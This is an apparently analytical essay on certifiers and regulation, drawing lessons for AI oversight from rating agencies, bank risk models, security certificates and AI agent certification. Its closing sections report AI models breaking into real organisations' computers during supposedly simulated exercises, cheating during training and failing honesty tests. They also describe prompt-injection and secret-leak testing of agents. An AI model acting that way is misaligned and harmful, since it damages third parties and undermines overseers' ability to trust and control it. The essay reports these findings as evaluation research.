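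The history fits Partnoy's theory but doesn't prove it. Ratings might have become more important after the early 1970s even without new rules, because there were more borrowers and more complicated products to judge. The economic historian Richard Sylla, whose work Smith and Wright discuss, considered the SEC's recognition of particular agencies a minor detail. Partnoy also argued that ratings must contain little information because the extra interest investors demand on bonds with the same rating changes over time. This argument is weak because investors may want more compensation for the same risk when they are nervous.

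Smith and Wright cite better evidence from Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan, whose research shows that once an agency is officially recognised, its ratings quickly begin to affect what companies pay to borrow. Recognition doesn't immediately make an agency's analysts any better, so at least part of a rating's value must come from the recognition itself.

### Who pays for a rating

The licence explains why borrowers would buy a poor-quality rating, and the fact that they pay the agencies helps explain why the rating might be too generous. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. The agencies then began to charge borrowers instead. In a Cato Institute (2002) article, the economist Lawrence White thought the main reason was probably cheap photocopying, which let investors read the ratings without buying them. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central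 railroad in 1970 had also made investors more nervous, so borrowers became more willing to pay for a rating. By the mid-2000s, borrowers' fees provided about 90 percent of the agencies' revenue, according to a later paper by Partnoy quoted in Varma's *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*.

This arrangement had benefits. Moody's never had more than four employees between 1920 and 1935, but by 1995 it had 560 analysts and S&P had 800. Sylla thought critics overlooked how much useful work those analysts did. Charging the borrower also lets an agency publish its ratings free to everyone.

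The difficulty is that a borrower can choose its judge. Suppose each agency honestly does its best but has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly giving a risky bond the top rating. If the borrower asks several agencies and publishes only the best result, and their mistakes are independent, its chance of getting the top rating is:

- 20 percent with one agency
- 36 percent with two
- 49 percent with three

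Published ratings can be too high even if no agency cheats. But an agency that keeps losing customers to more generous rivals has a strong reason to raise its own ratings.

Investors don't always object to inflated ratings. If an agency downgrades a bond, a fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds might have to sell it, probably at a bad price, so the fund would rather the rating stayed the same. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, published by Competition Policy International, quotes Moody's chief executive telling his board in 2007 that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends".

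### The mortgage ratings

The agencies' worst failure came in the market for mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. Holders of the junior claims took the first losses, so the senior claims could be much safer than the loans, as long as the loans didn't all default together.

A pool might hold two loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and have a senior claim that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If both borrowers would default in a national fall in house prices and otherwise repay, it is 10 percent. An agency could therefore estimate each loan's risk correctly but, by wrongly assuming independence, understate the senior claim's risk by a factor of ten.

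US house prices stopped rising in mid-2006, and many borrowers began to default at the same time. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. *Ratings Reform* (2014) cites research by Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford that found ratings of such structured products highly inaccurate.

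Lynch's *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* opens with a message from someone at a rating agency, hoping that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". One message can't show how many colleagues agreed. Many banks kept large amounts of these securities and lost heavily, which suggests that a lot of people believed the optimistic assumptions. The regulatory licence therefore only partly explains the bad ratings. It better explains what happened to the agencies afterwards.

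### What the agencies lost

The three main credit rating agencies at first lost little from their failures. They rated the energy company Enron a good credit risk until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001. Senate staff found a "disappointing lack of diligence", but all three kept their official recognition. The inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis was harsher, calling the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Yet the agencies' combined share of ratings fell only from 98.8 percent at the end of 2007 to 96.5 percent at the end of 2012, according to Carrier Management (2013).

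Congress tried to take away the licence with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. If Partnoy's theory fully explained the large agencies' dominance, they should then have lost much of their business. The 2012 figure is too early to test this, since the SEC didn't remove ratings from its capital rule for brokers until the end of 2013. But S&P still had 50 percent of ratings and Moody's 31.7 percent in later SEC figures, according to Egan-Jones, a small rival with a stake in the issue.

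One possible reason is that regulators still rely substantially on ratings despite the Act, as Bradshaw concludes in a law review article. Another is that private rules remain. An opinion article in Open Banker complains that many funds' investment guidelines still require a rating from S&P or Moody's, as do the rules for some widely used bond indices, one of which S&P owns. Customers may also prefer agencies they know. Whatever the reason, after 35 years in the law, a certificate can stay in customary use even when the law drops it. If hospital chains wrote a particular AI audit into their standard contracts, repealing the statute behind it might not change much.

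The large agencies can be overtaken, though. Bancroft (2026), in *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*, reports that Kroll, a much newer agency, led the market for rating mortgage securities in 2025. This was the market where the established agencies had done worst. Kroll's rise counts against entrenchment, although it took many years. Its lead doesn't show that its ratings are better, because borrowers choose the agency and might choose a lenient one.

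More regulation of the agencies could easily have made it harder for such a rival to succeed. White (2009) warned the Senate that detailed rules on how agencies must work would discourage new methods and probably protect existing agencies. He wanted regulators instead to stop requiring ratings. The SEC got more power to inspect the agencies, and its 2013 examination found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods. An agency could pass that check by faithfully following a bad method, as with an Illinois compliance audit.

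The rating agencies that kept their advantage were certifiers, like third-party evaluators in AI. Alder is more like a bank that sold mortgage securities with AAA ratings. Those banks profited from the ratings for a few years before the market for their securities collapsed. So the history of credit ratings strongly supports the fourth premise for a certifier that the law requires people to use, but gives much less support to the idea that a company with a good certificate would keep its advantage after customers found out the certificate was wrong.

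### When a third agency grew

More competition may make certificates worse, even though it is an obvious remedy for a market with only two or three certifiers. Moody's and S&P dominated the credit rating industry for most of its history. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened to the two firms' ratings as Fitch gained market share. They judged quality by how closely ratings matched the interest rates investors demanded and how well ratings predicted which borrowers would default.

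Ratings from Moody's and S&P rose as Fitch grew. They also matched interest rates less closely and predicted defaults less well. If the ratings had risen because borrowers had become safer, they should not have become worse at predicting defaults.

Competition reduces a rating agency's future profits, so by Klein and Leffler's reasoning the agency has less to lose from issuing an inaccurate rating. Competition also gives borrowers more chances to shop around. Either way, a third certifier helps only if the people choosing between certifiers want accuracy.

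This finding is not settled. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) tried to correct for this and found no significant link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. The effect of a new certifier seems to depend on who it is and how closely regulators are watching. Competition still can't be relied on to make certificates more accurate when companies choose and pay their own certifiers.

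### Banks that measured their own risk

Some bank rules went further and let the regulated firm assess its own risk. Starting in 2007, an international agreement known as Basel II let banks use their own models to decide how much capital they needed. Capital is the money from a bank's shareholders that can absorb losses before depositors and other lenders suffer. A bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed, which saved it money.

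Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how this worked in Germany, using central bank records of individual loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 chose to use their own models. These were the largest banks, because the system was expensive to set up, and they made about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show it had already used the model for at least three years.

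The approval process made a good comparison possible because banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, each bank had some loans under the new system and some under the old one, where capital requirements didn't depend on its estimates. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two banks, and both must estimate the chance that it defaults within a year. A low estimate reduces the capital requirement at the first bank but not at the second. If the first bank's estimates are consistently lower, the toolmaker's own risk can't explain the difference.

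The estimates that determined capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that didn't. The gap persisted when Behn and colleagues allowed for differences between banks. The estimates that determined capital requirements were also too low compared with actual outcomes in every year of the study, while the others were about right or slightly too high.

The errors were largest for the borrowers that the banks called safest. The next table divides the loans under the new system into four equal groups by predicted risk. The last two columns show the capital needed for each €100 of unsecured lending.

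| Predicted chance of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of predicted | Capital on banks' estimates | Capital on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The formula is steepest at the low end, which is also where slightly lowering an estimate saved a bank the most capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual defaults, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital across all these loans, or 76 percent more than they were required to have.

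The banks may have known that the loans were riskier than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8 percent interest on loans under the new system and 7.9 percent on the others, though interest rates were available for only a small part of the sample. Banks short of capital, which had the most to gain, estimated lower risk for the same borrower than well-capitalised banks did.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. If someone had simply lowered the estimates in the files, estimates for existing loans would have fallen when a portfolio moved to the new system, and they didn't. The bias was worse in loans made after the reform. One possibility is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers, once those impressions cost the bank money. A model that had passed every check could then produce worse estimates without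 anyone changing it.

The approved models ranked borrowers by risk well, slightly better than the other models did, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. An official who checked only the ranking would have missed the underestimate.

The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the smaller banks, which couldn't afford the system and so kept the higher capital requirements. This is stronger evidence for the third premise than the small compliance costs in AI, because passing the check gave large banks an advantage that small ones couldn't cheaply match. However, that advantage came from size rather than reputation. Among the 45, the largest banks understated risk somewhat less than the others. The study also doesn't compare the benefits of the extra lending with the danger of having too little capital.

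The German evidence supports Karnofsky's worry about Anthropic's old promise to pause. It suggests that AI companies would tend to find less risk when their risk assessment determined whether they could release a model, even if they were honest and a regulator had approved the assessment method.

### Dexia and FTX

Regulators can also use stress tests to estimate, under their own assumptions, how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical crisis. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA) published results for 90 banks. A bank passed if its core capital stayed above 5 percent of its assets, with safer assets counting for less. According to Dexia (2011), the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia started with €17.0 billion of core capital against €140.8 billion of assets measured this way, or 12.1 percent. In the test's crisis scenario this fell to 10.4 percent, and only eight banks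 did better, as FIRSTonline reported.

Less than 12 weeks later, Dexia was close to collapse, and Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for the bank's Belgian business. The test's imaginary crisis had not included a government defaulting on its debts, which investors feared most that year. The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, admitted that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*. Dexia also depended on short-term borrowing, and a bank can run out of cash while its capital still looks fine.

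The European Commission defended the stress test by saying that markets had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). Markets had deteriorated, but the defence is not very convincing, because a stress test is meant to show what happens when they do. An AI evaluation that left out the most worrying kind of misuse could produce an equally reassuring score.

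FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had no comparable official approval, but it worked hard to look as if it deserved it. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, publicly stressed the importance of regulation and accountability, according to an SEC (2022) complaint. Material for investors called FTX "the cleanest brand in crypto" and promoted its good relations with regulators and lawmakers, according to the law firm Labaton. The company raised more than $1.8 billion from investors after May 2019, Fortune (2022) reported.

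Bankman-Fried told investors that automated controls protected customers' money and that his private trading fund, Alameda, was just another customer. According to the SEC, he had exempted Alameda from those controls and given it almost unlimited credit, funded by customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

FTX is a very clear example of the first premise, since its reputation for safety far exceeded its practice, but it is a counterexample to the fourth. When customers began to doubt the company in November 2022, they rushed to withdraw their money, and it was bankrupt within days. No law required anyone to use FTX, and customers could try to leave with a few clicks. By contrast, borrowers still needed ratings from the rating agencies after the agencies had done enormous damage.

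Dexia proves that a bank can pass an official test comfortably and almost collapse within three months, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Of the 90 banks tested, 82 passed. Even if Dexia was the only one of those 82 to almost collapse that quickly, and the banks' fortunes were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 15. To judge whether the test was useful, one would also need to know how the eight banks that failed would have fared without help.

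Nobody has a figure for FTX comparable to the 82. Estimating how often companies that ask for regulation are hiding something would require a list of all the companies that asked, including the honest ones that never made the news.

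## Do security certificates identify secure firms?

A hospital chain that buys software can rarely inspect the supplier's computers, so it often asks for a security certificate. Four kinds are common in the United States. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls a company uses to protect customers' data, such as limits on who can log in. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Card companies require shops that process card payments to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for US government agencies.

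| Certificate | What the checker examines | Who checks | Who pays | Does anyone try to break in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over customers' data | Licensed independent accountants | The company | Only if the company chooses to arrange it |
| ISO 27001 | How the company finds, assigns and manages security risks | An accredited certification body | The company | Not as part of the audit |
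| Payment card standard | Detailed rules for systems that handle card data | An approved assessor, though small shops can assess themselves | The shop | Yes, at least once a year, but the shop's own staff may do it |
| FedRAMP | Federal security rules for cloud services | An outside assessor, then government reviewers | The company pays the assessor | Yes, alongside a long review of documents |

The company always pays its outside auditor, as borrowers pay rating agencies. For SOC 2 and ISO 27001, auditors mostly read documents, interview staff and sample records, which would favor Alder. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body behind SOC 2, is consulting on new criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), but companies would still choose their own auditors. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, writes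 that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility.

A certificate could still be informative if careless companies found it too much trouble to get. Testing this requires comparing companies that have the certificate with companies that don't, and the FTX case lacks that comparison.

### Online seals of trust

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) made this comparison for about half a million of the web's most popular sites. Some displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, or the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a rival linked to the Better Business Bureau. Shoppers saw these seals on registration and checkout pages.

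Edelman judged the sites by their behaviour, using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each web form a different email address and counted the messages that address received. It also installed the programs a site offered on an isolated virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-up advertisements and links to bad sites. A site that did badly on these tests counted as untrustworthy.

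| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Almost 95 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were fine. But a shopper who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less than before. By Bayes' rule, a seal is good news only if

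P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, the TRUSTe seal was more common among untrustworthy sites than trustworthy ones (0.38 percent versus 0.17 percent), the opposite of what we would expect if the seal identified trustworthy sites.

TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads and controlled for popularity and type of site. He made this comparison because members may have run more complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than plain pages can.

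BBBOnLine's better result is much less certain. Even if its members were no different from other sites, there would be about a 7 percent chance of finding three or fewer bad sites among the 287. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine turns negative, though that isn't statistically significant either. The study is good evidence that a lax seal can attract bad sites, but only weak evidence that a stricter one keeps them out.

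### Why a lax seal attracts worse applicants

In Spence's theory, a signal works when it costs bad applicants more than good ones. A seal granted without proper checks costs everyone about the same, so the sites that benefit most apply, and those may be the least trustworthy. Suppose a seal costs 5. A famous bookshop gains only 3 from it, because customers already trust the shop, but a site that sells its visitors' email addresses gains 20, so only the second site applies. If the certifier checked properly and made that site give up 30 in income from selling addresses, it wouldn't apply either.

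TRUSTe checked applicants lightly, relying mainly on what they said about themselves. Some of its rules repeated duties companies already had under federal law or card company rules. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and it decided that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. One member, MaxMoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. By contrast, BBBOnLine required applicants to join a local branch of the bureau, have a satisfactory record with complaints and meet about three dozen rules on privacy.

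Edelman argues that a bad seal can keep its value because some shoppers are slow to learn to ignore it, or never do. Later members can then exploit the reputation that respectable early members created. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were later rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 percent of its members in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006. However, Edelman applied recent ratings to the old membership lists, assuming that the sites hadn't changed.

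TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that Direct-Revenue and MaxMoolah, two of the four sites Edelman had named, were no longer members. Edelman had a conflict of interest, because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe was right that the tests and the seal covered different things, since a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But a harsh test would have marked down sites without the seal too, so harshness alone can't explain the gap between the two groups. Shoppers also probably read a seal with "trust" in its name as a promise of generally decent behaviour.

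Strict checking was also hard to expand. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones. Its separate "reliability" seal had lighter checks and about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy. Expanding strict checks is a smaller problem for frontier AI, where the laws' main duties cover only a handful of companies and an evaluator could spend months on each.

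### Target's stolen cards

According to Target's finance chief (Mulligan 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy*), the security company Trustwave certified on 20 September 2013 that the retailer complied with the payment card standard. Thieves were reportedly inside Target's network less than eight weeks later. They stole the details of about 40 million payment cards.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructed the attack from press reports and experts' analyses:

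1. The thieves sent infected emails to a refrigeration contractor and stole the password it used to reach Target's network.
2. They moved from the outer part of the network, probably a billing system, to the part that handled card payments.
3. They put software on the cash registers that copied each card's details just before Target's system encrypted them.
4. They sent the data out through other Target computers.

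Target's security software raised urgent alarms when the thieves installed programs to send the data out, but the security team didn't act on them. Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

The card standard required an extra login step, such as a code sent to a phone, for remote access to the payment network. The billing system was technically outside that network, so Target could have followed the rule and still left the thieves a way in. An assessor could also have confirmed that Target had alarm software without learning whether anyone would respond to an alarm. Trustwave may also have missed something, or Target's security may have slipped since September.

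Other certified companies were breached before Target. Digital Transactions, a payments industry publication, described a growing list of companies that had reported a breach less than a year after passing the inspection. But a list of victims can't show whether the standard works. If 95 percent of large retailers had the certificate and it halved their chance of a breach, about 90 percent of the victims would still be certified, because so few retailers would lack the certificate.

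The certificate didn't protect Target from the consequences of the breach. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* put the company's reported costs at $248 million. Customers' banks could trace the stolen cards to Target's shops within weeks, and companies have good reason to prevent harm that can be traced to them this way, even without a certificate.

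### A key that should have expired

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including messages in the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They had stolen a Microsoft *signing key*, a secret code that the company's systems use to confirm that someone has logged in. The key let them forge that confirmation for almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

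The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attack "was preventable and should never have occurred". It found several separate mistakes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage and hadn't finished a system to replace them automatically. The key should have worked only for consumers' accounts, but a flaw made it work for organisations' accounts too. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft, using a detailed activity log for which it had paid extra.

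The hackers broke into Microsoft's basic government cloud service, which FedRAMP had authorised. The board found that federal compliance rules did not consistently require good management of signing keys, so an assessor could have checked every rule and still missed the most important weakness.

Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections that Microsoft lacked. For example, Google recorded each login credential it issued where possible, so a forged one would have no matching record. An agency that looked only for a FedRAMP authorisation would have missed these differences. This is better evidence than the Target case that a certificate can hide a gap between rivals, although it concerns only one part of their security.

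### Too widely used to refuse

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that GCC High, a more secure version of Microsoft's government cloud, won authorisation from FedRAMP, the US government's security review program for cloud products, even though the reviewers could not establish how secure it was. The Justice Department had assessed and approved the product itself in early 2020, and FedRAMP's rules let agencies use it while FedRAMP's review continued.

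The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between computers. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied these. Microsoft called the request too challenging and later sent a paper without the requested details. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, the assessors Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP they couldn't get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully examine.

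FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work. A new director restarted it the next year with a different team, which finished reviewing only two of the product's many services. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. The team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product.

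Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. Lorimer (2026), a Microsoft vice-president, wrote in March 2026 that federal customers could rely on the company's service "with high confidence". ProPublica's findings don't prove him wrong, because the reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether the service was secure.

Unlike Alder, Microsoft did badly at the paperwork, but it passed anyway. Officials who knew about the problem still didn't remove Microsoft's advantage, which supports the fourth premise. But that advantage came less from a reputation for safety than from Microsoft's size and from customers who had already built their work around the product. The approval process did add to the advantage. FedRAMP's public list showed GCC High as "in process", which gave it free advertising, and other agencies took the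 Justice Department's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards.

The same could happen with AI. If an unfinished review doesn't count as a failure, a slow evaluator can't shut out a newcomer. But a large company could then let its review drag on until so many hospitals and agencies depended on its model that rejecting it would do too much harm.

### Which controls reduce losses

Some security controls seem to work. The Cyber Safety Review Board listed eight for login systems, such as frequent automatic replacement of keys and separate keys for each customer. It judged that each would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 attack, and at least one large cloud company already used each of them. The board recommended that the government check every year which of these controls each major supplier had, and publish the answers, including any refusal to answer. A buyer could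 learn more from these answers than from a certificate, because they would show differences between companies that had all been certified.

Actual losses are better evidence still. Mulligan's answers to the Senate give industry estimates for payment cards with a chip, which are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe. In Britain, losses on lost and stolen cards fell by 67 percent after 2004. In Canada, losses from copied cards fell by 72 percent between 2008 and 2012. These figures have no comparison group, and they leave out fraud that moved online, which doesn't require copying the card. Still, they show a large fall in the type of fraud that chips are meant to prevent, which is more persuasive than a certificate.

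Insurers can make similar comparisons for other controls, because they can ask customers about their security and later see who makes a claim. But these comparisons can overstate a control's effect. A company that uses a second login step probably also has better-trained staff and fewer outdated computers, which would partly explain its lower losses. A regulator that required only the login step could easily expect too much from it.

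### Attackers for hire

A company can also hire people to attack it in a *penetration test*. The testers try to break into an agreed set of systems and then report how they did it. The test measures outcomes, so a polished security policy won't help a company if the testers manage to copy its customer records.

Such a test is better at showing that a company is insecure than at showing that it is secure. Suppose a system has five serious weaknesses and the testers have an 80 percent chance of finding each one, independently. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent, but the chance that they find all five is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the company fixes everything in the report and advertises the result, its system will probably still have at least one serious weakness.

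The limits agreed for a test also affect what it can find. The payment card standard already requires penetration tests, but testers who attacked only Target's payment network could have missed the route through the contractor. Testers who started with a contractor's stolen password would have been much more likely to find it. A company that chooses the limits can therefore make a test much easier to pass, even when the testers really attack its systems.

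Attacks don't have to be expensive, though. SiteAdvisor's software tested hundreds of thousands of websites for behaviour that TRUSTe's forms hadn't detected. An AI model is easier to test this way than a company's whole network, because a program can send it thousands of hostile requests and count how often it complies.

### Certificates for AI

Companies can already buy two certificates for AI. One of them, ISO 42001, covers a company's *AI management system*, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for managing AI risks. Accredited certification bodies check the system, but as Zeltser notes, the certificate is aimed at that system, not at how an AI agent behaves. Alder could probably get this certificate quickly. The consulting firm KPMG has it, and so does Cursor, which makes a coding tool, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies.

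The AIUC-1 certificate is closer to a test of behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. An outside auditor reviews each company's documents and controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, which include trying to make the agent reveal secrets or follow an attacker's hidden instructions. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter and the auditor returns every year, which suits a product that changes often.

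The known holders mostly sell or use agents built for business:

- Cursor passed after two rounds of testing with several thousand scenarios, writes its employee Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*.
- Lovable, another coding company, announced its certificate in July 2026, in Gustafsson's *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* (2026).
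- KPMG (2026) announced one in August for aIQ Capture, its internal interviewing agent, after more than 900 tests.
- BlackLine, which makes accounting software, followed in November, according to Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.
- ElevenLabs and the automation company UiPath also hold it.

Most of these companies advertise being the first of their kind to get the certificate, so they evidently value it as marketing. A KPMG official was more careful, telling CFO Dive that certification was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk.

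Hostile tests make AIUC-1 more informative than a document review, but the company being certified still has a lot of control. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which product to submit and with which tools and data. It also chooses its auditor. Zeltser writes that documents alone can be enough for some requirements on safety and effects on society. Cursor's announcement that it passed gives no failure rate, although customers can request the full report. Two companies could both pass even if one's agent failed five times as often as the other's.

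AIUC also has more roles than a rating agency. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. According to Schellman, the first approved auditor, AIUC's team also looks for gaps before the audit and helps the company deal with them, and the process usually takes four to eight weeks. That help could make agents safer or just teach companies to pass AIUC's tests. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* says the company is a founding technical contributor to the standard it was certified against, and ElevenLabs is a contributor too.

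AIUC's founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to certify honestly, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused many accidents. The argument is reasonable for common faults that lead to claims, if AIUC bears enough of the risk itself. It is weaker for rare disasters, which might not produce a claim for decades.

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. His investment would be a conflict of interest if AIUC ever certified agents from Anthropic or its rivals, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has any influence over the standard.

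None of the AIUC-1 certificates listed here covers a frontier model's ability to help with a weapon. If a hospital chain bought a certified agent that ran on Alder's model, the certificate could offer some assurance that the agent wouldn't leak patients' records, but almost none about the model's catastrophic risks. Hospitals may soon see more of these certificates. In October 2026, the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an AI assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

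## Which results could regulators measure in AI safety?

A regulator could judge developers by results instead of certificates. It could test how models behave, count the incidents they cause, let courts hold developers liable for harm, or track what insurers charge to cover that harm. Birch, which has good engineering but little documentation, should do better on any of these measures than in a compliance audit. But each measure misses some dangers and can favour a company for reasons that have little to do with safety.

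### Tests the developer hasn't seen

In the simplest test, an evaluator gives every model the same unpublished tasks and counts the failures, as Gray Swan does for cheating and for help with weapons. This works well for common faults. If a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of runs, an evaluator has a 99 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once in 100 independent runs.

The method fails when nobody thinks of a task that would expose the problem. In 2026, several of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. When Anthropic built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely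 harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent.

So the behaviour had looked rare only because the situation that led to it was rare. An evaluator who had thought of that exercise would probably have found the problem within two or three runs. The exact rates may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes the same limit at OpenAI, where some failures appear only once the public starts using a model. Evaluators can add those failures to later tests once they learn of them.

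### When a safety score measures capability

A test can also favour the developer with the largest computers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed that this was true of many of the safety benchmarks in use at the time. They compared 26 chat models in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading.
2. They calculated the weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as a capability score.
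3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with the computing power used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
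|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% | 34% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in games | −50% | −32% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% | −67% |

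The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 68 percent with one another, so TruthfulQA was about as good a measure of capability as they were. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. A law requiring a high score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA would have favoured the companies that could afford the most computing, while a law based on the sycophancy test would have put them at a disadvantage.

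Even the choice of formula could decide which firm scores best. Two standard formulas measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Scores on one had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy itself, while scores on the other had only a 20 percent correlation. A regulator could easily choose the first without realising that it mostly rewards accuracy.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with models' general ability. If bigger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their scores should reflect that. But greater ability also makes a model more useful to criminals, and a score that rises with ability would hide that. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have one.

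The models in that study are long out of date, and later tests of behaviour have been less closely tied to capability. In 2025, some of the same researchers published MASK, the honesty test that xAI's coding model failed, and found that larger models knew more but were not more honest. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that sophisticated cheating attempts became more common during one training run, while Anthropic found that extra alignment training made its models less likely to explain away evidence of harm.

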